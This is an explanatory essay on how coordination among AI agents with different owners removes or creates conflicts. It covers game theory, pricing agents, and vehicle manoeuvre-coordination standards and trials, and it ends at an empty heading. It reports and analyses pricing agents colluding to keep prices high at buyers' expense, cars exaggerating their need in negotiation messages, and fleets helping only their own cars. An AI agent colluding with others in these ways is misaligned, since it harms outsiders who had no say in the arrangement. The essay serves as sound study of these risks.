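# When Coordination Among AI Agents from Different Owners Removes or Creates Conflicts

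## Which conflicts coordination can and cannot remove

An agent is a software system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal that someone has set for it. Examples include programs that drive cars or set a shop's prices, and language models that book travel. An agent's owner is the person or organisation it acts for. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "principal". Unlike agents that share an owner, agents with different owners cannot all take their orders from one place. They increasingly meet at road junctions, in markets and on computers that several people use at once, and their goals usually overlap in part and clash in part.

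A coordination channel is anything that lets agents from different owners adjust to one another. It can be messages, a program that several agents all use, or publicly visible prices, since one seller's agent can react to another's price without exchanging messages with it. Some channels have a protocol, which is a set of agreed rules for which messages agents may send and what each message obliges them to do. What the agents settle among themselves can also affect outsiders, meaning people who had no part in it, such as a buyer who pays a price that two sellers' agents arrived at, or a pedestrian who steps out while two cars are working out who goes first.

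Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a fairly exact account of when a channel can help. It assigns each participant a payoff for every outcome, a number that reflects everything the participant cares about, with higher numbers being better. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing only their own. An equilibrium can still be wasteful, meaning that another outcome would be better for everyone. Hammond and colleagues define conflict in roughly this way, as any outcome among agents with partly clashing interests where someone could be made better off without making anyone else worse off. Their definition covers wars, lawsuits and overfished lakes. These are the outcomes a channel could in principle improve, because an agreement can benefit both sides only by removing waste.

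### Zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, whatever one side gains the other loses. Suppose two agents each pick heads or tails. If the picks match, agent A wins 1 from agent B, and if they differ, B wins 1 from A. An agent that picks at random with equal odds breaks even on average whatever its opponent does, so neither has to accept an average below zero.

The minimax theorem extends this to every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many choices. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, state it as

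max over x of min over y of xᵀAy = min over y of max over x of xᵀAy = V,

where A is the table of the first player's payoffs, and x and y are the probabilities with which the two players mix their choices. The left side is the most that the first player can secure against the most damaging reply. The right side is the lowest level to which the second player can hold the first. The theorem is that these two numbers are equal, and their common size V is the value of the game.

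In a two-player zero-sum game, no agreement can help both sides once each can secure the game's value, V, alone. Suppose a deal gives the first player w on average and the second player −w. The first player does better by refusing if w is below V, and the second does better by refusing if w is above V. If w equals V, both may sign, but neither gains anything. Repeating the game does not help, because a series of zero-sum games is itself zero-sum. Talking does not help either. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) point out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that, under pure conflict, any message one agent would like the other to hear is one the other would rather not hear. Hammond and colleagues leave these games out of their list of cooperation failures because the players have no joint gain to miss.

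When coordination appears to have solved a "zero-sum dilemma", either the game was not zero-sum or somebody changed it. Suppose two delivery robots with different owners both need the only charging bay in a building. Only one can have it, but both lose time if they block each other in the corridor, so the game is not zero-sum. An agreement about who goes in can save that time, but it cannot produce a second bay, and installing one would change the game.

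Payments can also create a common interest, but only if the bay is worth more to the owner who doesn't have it. Say it is worth 10 to A's owner and 4 to B's owner, and B has it. Without payments, any change that helps one hurts the other. If A can pay B 6 to leave, A's owner gains 4 and B's owner gains 2. Dafoe and colleagues argue more generally that a costly action that benefits someone else can introduce common interest, provided the two sides' payoffs are not perfectly opposed. If the bay is worth 10 to both owners, no payment can leave both better off, because B's owner would need more than 10 to gain and A's owner would need to pay less than 10.

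Few possible games seem to have exactly opposed payoffs. Dafoe and colleagues cite a classification of the simplest two-player games, in which each player has two choices, into 144 types based on how the players rank the outcomes. The overwhelming majority of these types contain some common interest. Hughes and colleagues drew 1,000 such games with random payoffs and found very few in which the players' combined payoff was close to constant across outcomes. Neither result comes from a sample of real encounters, so they are better evidence of how specific the payoffs must be for a game to be zero-sum than of how often drivers or traders face one.

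Adding a third player matters more than any of this, because two players may gain by joining against the third even when the payoffs sum to a constant and no outcome improves on another for everyone. Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a game they call Matching. Three players each pick one of two actions. If all three pick the same action, each gets a third of the prize. If one differs, that player gets nothing and the other two get half each. When the third player sticks to one action, the other two do best by both switching to the opposite action, but if only one of them switches, that player gets nothing.

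Hughes and colleagues found that agents which learned separately, each from its own rewards, failed to make that switch unless they started there, and ended up with a third each. The researchers also found that in 54% of 1,000 random three-player games, some fixed behaviour by one player left the other two in a similar dilemma. A communication channel between those two would have solved their problem, but all of their gain would have come from the third player.

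### Who waits at a crossing

Most encounters between agents of different owners fall between pure conflict and pure common interest. For example, two cars reach a narrow crossing at the same moment. Each can go or wait, and each car's payoffs are as follows.

| | Other car goes | Other car waits |
|---|---|---|
| **This car goes** | −100 | 0 |
| **This car waits** | −2 | −4 |

If the cars collide, each loses 100. A car that waits while the other passes loses 2. If both wait, each loses 4, because they have wasted time and still have to decide who goes first.

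There are two obvious equilibria, one for each car going first, but two identical cars with no signal have no way to choose between them and can only act at random. Let p be the probability that the other car goes. The expected payoff is −100p for going and −2p − 4(1 − p), or −4 + 2p, for waiting. A car will randomize only if these are equal, which gives p = 4/102, or a little under 4%. Each car then expects to lose about 3.9 per encounter. Collisions happen about once in 650 encounters, while both cars wait in 92% of encounters, which accounts for roughly 94% of each car's expected loss.

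The cars could use a fair coin that both can see, with the first going on heads and the second on tails. Each would then wait half the time and lose 1 on average instead of 3.9. Nobody has to enforce the result. A car whose turn it is to wait expects the other to go, so it would lose 100 instead of 2 if it went too. A car whose turn it is to go expects the other to wait, so it would lose 4 instead of nothing if it waited too.

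Roth's lecture notes on algorithmic game theory, *NETS 412* (2017), describe a nearly identical game in which a car gains 1 by passing safely and nothing by stopping. Without a signal, each car goes with probability 1/101 and gains nothing on average. With a traffic light, each gains one half on average. The traffic light creates a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared source of randomness suggests an action to each player, and each does best by following the suggestion if the others follow theirs. The cars could not produce the same result by making independent random choices.

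Even with a coin toss available, the owners can disagree about who should wait. A rule that the first owner's car always goes first also gives a total loss of 2 per crossing, and the car that always waits still does better than with no rule, losing 2 instead of 3.9. Both owners therefore want an agreement, but they prefer different ones. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* describes this as a distributional problem that remains even when both sides see that they should coordinate. Its example is two friends who want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers.

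According to the same article, repetition can make things worse, because one side may forgo agreement now in the hope of a better one later. The crossing figures support this. For a car that would otherwise always wait, one encounter without agreement leaves it 1.9 worse off. If holding out once would win it permanent priority, it would gain 2 at every later crossing and recover the loss at the first one. With the coin, it would lose 2.9 by holding out and could gain only 1 per crossing, so it would need three later crossings to break even. An even split therefore makes holding out less attractive, though the car may still be tempted to do it.

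Commitment is dangerous in this game. A car that visibly made itself unable to stop would force the other to wait and so always get its preferred outcome, but if both cars did this at once, they would crash.

Agents with the same aim also have to share the same rule, because agents following different rules, each sensible on its own, can do far worse than agents with no special rule. Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on different driving conventions. One learned the American practice of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned an Indian convention of pulling to the left. When the two had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle together, they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. The researchers designed the rules to clash and gave the agents no way to tell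 each other which convention they followed, so the result does not estimate how often agents would fail on a real road.

### The prisoner's dilemma, and what talk can do

At the crossing, neither car benefits from breaking an agreement once it is in place. In a social dilemma, however, each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, yet all do worse when nobody cooperates than when everyone does. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, shown here with the payoffs that *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used to test language models. The first number in each cell is agent A's payoff and the second is agent B's.

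| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A gets 1 more by defecting in both cases, and the same holds for B, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

If the two agents can talk before they act, they can exchange what game theorists call cheap talk, which is messages that bind nobody and don't change the payoffs. Cheap talk works well at the crossing. A car that announces "I will wait" gives the other a reason to go, and once the other is going, waiting is the first car's best choice. Cheap talk doesn't resolve the prisoner's dilemma, because an agent that announces "I will cooperate" still gains 1 by defecting afterwards, and the listener gains 1 by defecting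 whether or not the announcement was sincere.

Tewolde and colleagues list two other devices that fail for the same reason. One is the shared random signal that worked at the crossing. Here, an agent that receives the suggestion to cooperate does better by ignoring it. The other is letting one agent move first and show its choice. If the first mover cooperates, the second still gets 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating.

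A binding commitment can remove the conflict if it has the right condition attached. Such a commitment holds even if the agent that made it would rather break it. Dafoe and colleagues describe an agent that can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other agent does. The other agent must then choose between cooperating for a payoff of 2 and defecting for a payoff of 1, so it cooperates. An unconditional promise would fail even if it were perfectly binding, because the other agent could defect and get 3.

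Agents can also remove this conflict with an enforceable contract that requires anyone who defects against a cooperator to pay the cooperator an amount t. If t is above 1, cooperation is the better choice whatever the other agent does. Defecting against a cooperator yields 3 − t, which is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation, and cooperating with a defector yields t, which is more than the 1 from mutual defection. Although the payment itself is zero-sum, the contract can leave both agents better off because the game is not.

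Something has to make the commitment binding. Dafoe and colleagues mention reputation, legal contracts, delegation to a trusted third party, and tamper-resistant hardware or programs that execute an agreement automatically. Some of these penalize breaking the commitment, and others remove the option of breaking it. All of them rely on infrastructure that two agents meeting for the first time may not share.

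Without any such device, current language models mostly defect, as the theory predicts. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on the prisoner's dilemma and three other social dilemmas. Five of the six defected consistently, usually every time. The oldest, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the fourth. The researchers had told each model to maximise its own points, which makes defecting the correct choice. The result is weak evidence of how the same models would treat a stranger if their owners had asked for something else. It does suggest that owners who ask only for the best result for themselves should not count on their agents to cooperate out of goodwill without such a device.

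### When the agents will meet again

Agents can sometimes cooperate without outside enforcement if they expect to deal with each other again. Let δ be the probability, after each round of the prisoner's dilemma, that there will be another. δ can also represent patience, meaning the weight an agent gives to the next round's payoff relative to this one's. Economists call it the discount factor. Suppose both agents follow this rule: cooperate until either agent defects, then defect in every later round.

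An agent that keeps cooperating expects

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 / (1 − δ).

An agent that defects now gets 3 at once and 1 in every later round:

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ / (1 − δ).

Cooperation is worthwhile if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ ≥ 1/2. An agent that defects gains 1 in the current round and loses 1 in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is δ / (1 − δ), which equals 1 when δ = 1/2, so the agents can sustain cooperation if they expect, on average, at least one more meeting.

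The threat in this rule is believable, because once both agents are defecting, neither can gain by returning to cooperation alone. But the rule requires that each agent can see what the other did and that neither knows in advance which round will be the last, and real agents may not meet these conditions. If they knew the last round, both would defect in it, which would remove any reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. An agent that misreads a cooperative move as a defection also sets off the same permanent punishment as a real defection would.

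Even when all the conditions hold, cooperation is only one possible result. Two agents that defect in every round are also in equilibrium, however patient they are. Tewolde and colleagues note that every mechanism they study, including contracts, makes the good outcome possible for self-interested agents without ruling out the bad one. Getting the agents to the better equilibrium is still partly a coordination problem, like the one at the crossing.

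### Bringing in the outsider

The mathematics of repeated play applies whether or not the cooperation benefits anyone else. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on Robert Aumann, who shared the 2005 economics award, lists both firms that collude to keep prices high and farmers who share pastures or irrigation systems as applications of the same theory. The *Press release* for the same award credits the approach with explaining merchant guilds, organised crime and international trade agreements.

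A market with two sellers illustrates the difference. Both sell the same product, which costs 40 per unit to make, and buyers take 100 − P units in total when the price is P. They buy from the cheaper seller, or divide evenly between the two if the prices are equal. Buyers' surplus is the amount they would have been willing to pay minus the amount they do pay.

| | Price 40 | Price 70 |
|---|---|---|
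| **Units sold** | 60 | 30 |
| **Sellers' joint profit** | 0 | 900 |
| **Buyers' surplus** | 1,800 | 450 |
| **Total** | 1,800 | 1,350 |

A price of 70 gives the sellers the largest joint profit they can get. Compared with a price of 40, it costs the buyers 1,350. Of that, 900 goes to the sellers, and the other 450 is lost because 30 units that buyers valued above the cost of production are no longer made.

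Without coordination, the sellers cannot keep the price at 70 in a single round. Each earns 450 at that price, but a seller that drops to 69 takes the whole market and earns 899, while the other earns nothing. If both drop to 69, each earns 449.50. The payoffs of 899, 450, 449.50 and 0 rank in the same order as the 3, 2, 1 and 0 of the prisoner's dilemma. The sellers have the same incentive to undercut each other at every lower price until they reach 40, where a seller that charges more sells nothing and one that charges less makes a loss. Both charging 40 is the Nash equilibrium of a single round. That price is called the competitive price, and economists use it as the baseline for measuring how far sellers have raised prices.

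The competitive price equals the cost in this example only because the two products are identical. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) models two sellers whose products differ somewhat, so a small price cut wins over only some of the other's customers. Competition then leaves both sellers a modest margin, and a high price is collusive only to the extent that it exceeds the competitive price. As before, a seller profits most from undercutting a cooperative rival, then from joint high prices, then from competition, and least from being undercut.

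The sellers can sustain a high price the way players sustain cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by punishing anyone who defects. Suppose they charge 70 until someone undercuts and then charge 40 forever. Keeping to 70 is worth 450 / (1 − δ) to each seller, where δ is the discount factor, while undercutting is worth almost 900 once and nothing afterwards. The high price therefore holds if δ is at least about one half, nearly the same threshold as in the prisoner's dilemma. With n sellers, each would get only 900/n per round from sharing the market, and the threshold would rise to about 1 − 1/n, which is about two thirds for three sellers and four fifths for five.

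Keppo and colleagues also find that, in their model, if one seller has poorer data on the other's prices, both have to be more patient for the high price to survive, because a seller that cannot reliably detect undercutting cannot credibly threaten to punish it. Long horizons, few participants and a clear view of one another's behaviour help agents escape a prisoner's dilemma, but in a market they also help sellers keep prices high. Economists have since tested whether pricing programs sustain high prices in practice.

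Collusion is explicit when rivals agree through communication to restrain competition, and tacit when they keep prices high by reacting to one another without communicating an agreement. Hammond and colleagues doubt that this distinction will stay clear for software agents, which can communicate in ways very different from ours and can also act in step simply because they have a common origin. The distinction doesn't change the price buyers pay, but it can determine whether anyone has broken the law.

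The two sellers face a real social dilemma. Leaving it unsolved loses them 900, but it also keeps the price at 40 for the public. Although *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, by Dafoe and colleagues, mostly argues for making machines better at cooperating, it lists comparable cases as potential downsides, from bidders who rig an auction to students who share answers in an exam. Societies deliberately keep people from cooperating in these cases, even though each looks like successful cooperation to anyone who examines only the participants' payoffs.

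The market example is easy to judge because the buyers lose more than the sellers gain, but other cases will be harder. An arrangement between agents may help them more than it harms an outsider and still be unfair to the outsider, who was never asked. Agreements can also benefit outsiders, such as the drivers queuing behind two cars that quickly settle who goes first. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of collusion between language-model agents in simulated markets, cites work by Idowu and colleagues, who call telling harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation the "boundary problem" and list it as an open challenge. The agents' payoffs alone are not enough to tell the two apart, since the sellers' profits and the prisoner's dilemma have the same structure, so someone has to work out who else the agreement affects and how much, if at all, it harms them.

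## Cars that negotiate who goes first

Cars with different owners meet at junctions and slip roads without having agreed who goes first. The two cars at the narrow crossing did badly because they had no signal telling them which should wait. Real roads have traffic lights and right-of-way rules, but these cannot adjust to what each driver needs at that moment. A car can sit at a red light with nobody else around, or wait on a slip road for a gap that a passing car could have opened by slowing slightly. Engineers have therefore been developing radio messages that let automated cars share their plans and ask each other to change them.

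### What the messages carry

The simplest of these is the basic safety message, in which a car repeatedly broadcasts its position, speed and similar data. SAE International, an engineering society that writes many of the car industry's standards, defines the format in its standard J2735. The European counterpart is the cooperative awareness message. Both messages describe the car that sends them and contain no requests. SAE International's *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023), usually known as J3186, defines messages that cars can use to coordinate a manoeuvre. ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications, is working on a similar system, the Manoeuvre Coordination Service, and laid the groundwork in *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS); Pre-standardization study*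 (2024), or TR 103 578.

ETSI builds on four classes of cooperation from another SAE standard, J3216.

| Class | What the sender transmits | Road example |
|---|---|---|
| **Status-sharing** | What is happening now | A broken-down car reports that it is blocking a lane |
| **Intent-sharing** | What the sender plans to do | A car broadcasts the path it will take through a right turn |
| **Agreement-seeking** | A proposal that others can refuse | A car asks another to slow down so that it can change lanes |
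| **Prescriptive** | An instruction backed by public authority | An ambulance tells the cars ahead to clear a path |

Sharing plans can help even if the cars don't negotiate. ETSI points out that cars cannot observe one another's routes or how hard each is willing to brake, so they drive more slowly and wait for larger gaps. A car that knows another's planned path doesn't need to be as cautious.

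In ETSI's design, a car that receives a prescriptive message checks whether the message is genuine and plausible and remains responsible for accepting it, much as a car today responds to a red light. In all four classes, therefore, the agent that receives the message decides how to respond, although the law may leave it little choice.

### How two cars reach an agreement

Suppose a car wants to move into a lane where another car has the right of way. *Towards effective V2X maneuver coordinations*, by Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues at Toyota and Universidad Miguel Hernández in Spain, presents a full procedure for this that fits the J3186 framework. "V2X" is the industry's abbreviation for radio links between a vehicle and anything else.

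1. Both cars broadcast their planned paths for the next few seconds. Each sends an update when its plan changes significantly, and at least once a second otherwise.
2. The first car sends a request that identifies both cars and the manoeuvre and gives the time by which it expects to finish. It repeats the request every tenth of a second until the other car accepts or one second has passed.
3. If the second car agrees, it sends an acceptance, also every tenth of a second, until it hears back. If it declines, it promptly sends another ordinary message about its own plan, from which the first car can tell that it has not accepted.
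4. The first car sends a confirmation. The second car slows to open a gap, and the first moves over.
5. Both return to ordinary broadcasting once the first car has changed lanes, or three seconds after the expected finish if it has not managed to.

The second car waits for the confirmation because otherwise it might brake for a car that never received its acceptance. The procedure had no message for cancelling a manoeuvre early, and the researchers recommend adding one. Without such a message, a car may keep a gap open for several seconds after the other car can no longer use it.

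In ETSI's version, every car broadcasts a reference trajectory, which is the path it intends to drive and which must not conflict with any other car's. A car can also broadcast a requested trajectory, which is a path it would prefer but cannot take because a car with priority is in the way. The car with priority accepts the request by changing its own reference trajectory to make room. If the cars still disagree about whether their paths conflict, both must fall back on something safe, usually slowing down. A car that follows these rules always has a safe plan while it requests a better one, so a refusal delays it but does not put it in danger.

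An extended version adds explicit acceptances and refusals, and a number between −1 and 1 for how much each path would suit or inconvenience the car. A value of −1 stands for the path the car would take if all the other equipped cars agreed to all its requests, and 1 stands for the most it would do to help another car. A car that receives a request works out how it could comply, and accepts if the inconvenience is small enough. ETSI concedes that these numbers are subjective and that manufacturers will calculate them differently. The numbers are therefore close to cheap talk, since a manufacturer could make its cars exaggerate how badly they need a gap.

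The American and European designs also describe a manoeuvre differently. ETSI's groundwork uses only trajectories, whereas J3186 also lets a car request a box-shaped section of road, defined by its position or by the vehicles around it. ETSI says both organisations will consider these differences when they try to harmonise their standards. Until the standards are harmonised, a car built for one system may be unable to interpret a request from a car built for the other.

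### Why negotiations fail

Molina-Masegosa and colleagues tested their procedure in a simulation of a 5 km motorway with three lanes in each direction. Four fifths of the vehicles were cars, with a target speed of about 120 km/h, and the rest were trucks, with a target speed of about 80 km/h. The table gives the outcomes as percentages of all attempts to coordinate a lane change.

| Vehicles per km of lane | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
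|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lane change succeeded** | 62.3 | 54.8 | 43.1 | 27.0 |
| **Other car was already helping or asking someone else** | 9.2 | 8.3 | 14.1 | 24.9 |
| **Cars agreed, but the change was not finished in time** | 26.4 | 33.3 | 38.3 | 43.1 |
| **Cars agreed, but the first moved to a different lane** | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| **Messages were lost** | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |

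Radio failures hardly mattered in these conditions. The largest problem was that traffic changed after the two cars had agreed. Each had planned about five seconds ahead, but other vehicles braked or changed lanes during that time and the planned gap no longer worked. An agreement between two cars covers only those two, and other vehicles affect them more in dense traffic.

The percentages probably make the system look worse than it would feel to a passenger. A car that found its partner busy could ask again immediately, often several times, so one delayed lane change could count as many failures. As traffic grew denser, the success rate fell, but the number of successful lane changes per vehicle per hour rose because cars had more reason to ask. The researchers suggest that a busy car should announce when it will be free so that others stop asking until then, but they had not yet tested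 this.

The simulation's list of possible outcomes has no entry for a car that is free to help but refuses because helping would slow it down. The results therefore show how often willing cars fail to coordinate, and cars that put their owners first could do worse.

### From standards to the road

ETSI has been slow to finish TS 103 561, the technical specification for its service. It was already defining the service in 2019, when Correa, Alms and colleagues proposed in *Infrastructure Support for Cooperative Maneuvers in Connected and Automated Driving* that roadside equipment should help cars coordinate. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues cite a June 2024 draft numbered 0.0.8. In January 2026, Leiva Ricart and Domingo Mateu still described the standard as "ongoing" in *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in Scenarios*.

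Leiva Ricart and Domingo Mateu put the draft messages into a prototype car with a motorway autopilot and tested it on a proving ground. A neighbouring car sent a request to cut in, the prototype slowed to open a gap, and the other car merged. The researchers conclude that the messages can work in a real automated driving system in real time. The test used two cars, both ready to cooperate, so it left out the busy partners and unexpected traffic that caused most of the failures in the simulation.

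Cars from different owners will also run different driving software. *Cooperative Maneuver Coordination for Prioritization of Public Transport and Emergency Vehicles* (Nichting, Lobig and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of coordination between such cars, using real vehicles from several German organisations, including Daimler and the German Aerospace Center. The vehicles shared their planned paths and adjusted to one another without explicit yes-or-no answers, and ordinary cars made way for public transport and emergency vehicles. The researchers found the method effective when planned paths conflicted, but they call the result a proof of concept and say differences between the driving systems caused particular difficulties.

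Simpler status and warning messages reached public roads earlier, but adoption varied by region. In Europe, Volkswagen made them standard on the Golf it launched in 2019. The US road-safety regulator proposed in 2017 to require basic safety messages in new cars but withdrew the proposal in 2023. In 2024 the US communications regulator adopted rules for a newer radio technology, based on mobile-phone standards, that carries the same kind of message. China's government chose 20 cities and city groups that year to test roads, vehicles and computing systems that work together. The negotiation trials of 2025 and 2026 still involved prototypes and small groups of vehicles.

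### Reserving a place in the junction

Cars can all deal with a manager at the junction instead of negotiating with one another. Dresner and Stone developed this approach at the University of Texas at Austin and described it in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (2008), where they compare it to booking a hotel room. An approaching car sends the manager its arrival time, speed, size and braking ability, and the manager decides whether the car can cross safely.

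The manager divides the junction into a grid of small tiles and simulates the car's path across them. If every tile is free at the moment the car would occupy it, the manager reserves those tiles and sends back a confirmation with instructions on how to accelerate. If another car has already reserved any of them, the manager rejects the request, and the car slows down and tries again. No car may enter without a reservation, and a car that has not received a confirmation acts as if it has none, so a lost message causes a delay but not a collision.

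This lets cars from all directions cross at once, narrowly missing each other. In a simulation with one lane in each direction, Dresner and Stone raised traffic until it overwhelmed every traffic-light timing they tried. At that level of traffic, a reservation system with a grid of only four tiles added less than a tenth of a second to the average journey. In a later version with three lanes in each direction and turning cars, the average delay reached about 0.35 seconds in the heaviest traffic.

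These figures assume that every car is automated. To accommodate human drivers, Dresner and Stone kept the traffic lights and let automated cars cross on red if they had a reservation. When half the drivers were human, automated cars gained a little and human drivers did no worse than with ordinary lights. When only 5% were human, the researchers switched to a scheme that gave one lane at a time a green light, leaving more of the junction free for reservations. Average delay fell sharply, but in lighter traffic human drivers waited longer than with ordinary lights.

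Dresner and Stone argue that the benefit to the other 95% of vehicles far outweighs the human drivers' longer wait. They may be right about total waiting time, but the people who lose are outside the booking system, and some may be unable to afford a car that can use it. The scheme is a milder version of the sellers' agreement on price, since part of the participants' gain comes from people who cannot take part. Unlike the sellers' agreement, it also produces a large overall gain, and a city could use some of that gain to shorten the human drivers' wait.

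Researchers have since tried central coordination with real vehicles. *Real-world implementation of maneuver coordination service for unsignalized intersections* (2025), a study from the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya, compared a central algorithm with uncoordinated driving on a closed test track. Coordination shortened crossing times, improved traffic flow and lowered the risk of collision. The messages also included the paths of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. In a second, less predictable test, the vehicles had to negotiate around these people. This took longer, but the manoeuvres were still safe.

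### Can messages dissolve crash dilemmas?

In the trolley problem, a standard thought experiment in ethics, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Debates about self-driving cars have produced similar cases, such as a car that must either hit a pedestrian or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger. One response is that cars which communicate could avoid such situations altogether. The argument has four premises:

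1. A car faces a dilemma of this kind only when every manoeuvre still open to it would hurt someone.
2. Fewer manoeuvres remain open as the car gets closer to the danger, because braking and steering take time and distance.
3. Cars that share their plans can detect a conflict before their sensors would, and other cars can move to make room.
4. With this extra time and room, at least one manoeuvre will be harmless.

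It would follow that communicating cars never have to choose whom to hit. The first premise is nearly true by definition, and basic physics supports the second. A car travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 45 metres to stop. If a stationary car comes into view around a bend 30 metres ahead, the moving car will hit it at about 14 metres per second. If the stationary car had sent a warning one second before it came into view, the moving car would have had 55 metres and could have stopped with about 10 metres to spare.

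The third premise is true only of road users who send messages. ETSI expects equipped cars to share the road with unequipped ones for a long time. Equipped cars can partly compensate by sharing what their sensors detect, so one car can alert another to an unequipped van around the corner. They still cannot detect what the van's driver intends to do or send the driver a request to move.

Pedestrians are even harder to coordinate with because they can change direction almost instantly and are not confined to lanes. J3216 allows for pedestrians and cyclists who carry compatible devices, but a device can report only where someone is and perhaps where they are heading. It cannot report that a child is about to run after a ball. ETSI suggests that cars should not start a coordinated manoeuvre in places with many vulnerable road users, bad weather or chaotic traffic. A car is also likely to run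 out of options in these places, so negotiation may be least available where it is most needed.

An early warning helps only if the car acts on it promptly. ETSI notes that a car at 100 km/h covers almost three metres in a tenth of a second. If the car in the example spent a full second negotiating before it braked, it would use up the 25 metres that the warning had gained. It should therefore start braking at once and negotiate, if at all, while it slows down. Most of the crash prevention probably comes from cars sharing their status and plans early, since a car can use that information without anyone's agreement.

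A car with a mechanical failure, such as lost brakes, cannot use the options that messages create, but other cars may still be able to avoid it. Dresner and Stone simulated this by making one car stop dead in a busy junction and counting how many vehicles had crashed a minute later. With six lanes in each direction, all cars automated and a manager that did nothing, an average of 91 vehicles crashed. The average fell to 3.2 when the manager stopped granting reservations, and to 1.8 when it also sent an emergency message that every car received. These figures include the car that failed.

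The manager has to detect the failure quickly. When Dresner and Stone delayed its response by five seconds, about as many cars crashed as when it responded immediately but no car received the emergency message. For shorter delays, each second did roughly as much harm as another 20% of cars missing the message.

The figure of 91 also exposes a weakness in the overall argument. A channel can give cars more options, but whoever runs the system may use those options to move traffic faster. Cars in the junction routinely passed so close together that the researchers had programmed them to ignore what looked like imminent collisions. The system had used the room created by coordination to move more traffic, which left little margin when something broke.

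Dresner and Stone nevertheless estimate that their system would reduce collisions at junctions by more than 80%. They start from a US government report that blamed driver error for over 95% of accidents, and count about three cars in each remaining accident instead of one. The estimate assumes that automated drivers remove human error without adding a significant number of errors of their own, an assumption their simulation could not test.

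Messages can create dilemmas. ETSI suggests that cars could use the service to reduce the damage from a crash they can no longer avoid, with nearby equipped cars taking part. For example, a truck whose brakes have failed might message a car that could let it through by swerving onto a rough verge. The car's software would then have to decide how much risk to impose on its own passengers to protect strangers, a decision it would not have faced without the message.

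The fourth premise is therefore too strong. The argument supports only the weaker conclusion that early messages should make these dilemmas rarer among equipped cars in working order, provided the cars keep some of the extra room as a safety margin. A car must still be able to cope when no other car answers, and SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), the current edition of J3216, states that nothing in it should suggest that automated driving needs cooperation to be safe.

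### Who should give way

At the narrow crossing, both cars lost if they failed to agree. But in many real requests, such as when a car asks for a gap on the motorway, traffic law has already decided who goes first, and the car with priority loses nothing by refusing. ETSI's rules reflect this by requiring the car without priority to change its plan to avoid a conflict, while allowing the car with priority to change its plan if it finds that acceptable.

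Suppose that opening a gap delays the helpful car by 1 second and saves the other car 5, and that every car asks for help as often as others ask it. If all cars help, each gains 4 seconds for every pair of requests, one made and one received. If none do, each gains nothing. A car that accepts help but never gives it gains 5 seconds, and one that gives help but never receives it loses 1. These outcomes rank in the same order as in the prisoner's dilemma, so a car programmed only to minimise its own travel time should refuse to help.

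Repeated dealings, the usual remedy, work poorly here. Two cars on a motorway may never meet again, and if they do, they may not recognise each other, because cars have to change the identifier in their messages from time to time. ETSI mentions that these changes are a nuisance partway through a manoeuvre. They also make it hard for a car to gain a reputation for refusing.

But a manufacturer or fleet operator usually sets the policy for thousands of cars, and some of the cars that request help from them will belong to the same fleet. If a fleet makes up a share *m* of equipped traffic, each favour by one of its cars delays that car by 1 second and saves the fleet 5*m* seconds on average. Helping everyone is then better for the fleet than helping no one if *m* is above one fifth. Smaller fleets would still have reason to refuse, and a fleet of any size would do better by helping only its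 own cars. If manufacturers did that, cars would cooperate only within their own fleets, although the channel was meant to help cars from different fleets cooperate.

The best argument for cars that cooperate by default therefore supports a common rule. Before a journey, owners do not know whether their car will ask for help or be able to give it, and on these figures a rule of helping leaves everyone better off over many journeys. Regulators could require the rule, or manufacturers could agree on it and test each other's cars. It would need a limit, such as helping only when the delay is short and the manoeuvre is safe. ETSI's procedure already has roughly this form, since it accepts requests below a certain cost. A shared limit would also require a shared way of measuring cost, which ETSI has not proposed.

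Cars that always give way would invite abuse. ETSI is concerned that drivers of unequipped cars will take advantage of remotely supervised vehicles. On a motorway, a human driver could take a gap that one automated car had opened for another. The cars behind also have to slow down, but neither the request nor the acceptance takes them into account. If giving way saves one driver 5 seconds and delays ten others by 1 second each, it adds 5 seconds of delay overall, so a sensible default would count the delay to the cars behind as well.

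When two cars with an equal claim want to enter the same gap from either side, ETSI gives it to the first to announce its plan. Dresner and Stone's basic manager likewise serves cars in the order they ask. This rule is simple and usually avoids conflict, but it gives manufacturers a reason to make their cars ask as early as possible. Dresner and Stone encountered a version of this problem when cars further back in a queue reserved space that the front car needed, leaving it stuck. They fixed it by having the manager estimate each car's distance from the junction and reject requests from cars behind one it had just turned down.

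## Aircraft and cars that receive conflicting or false instructions

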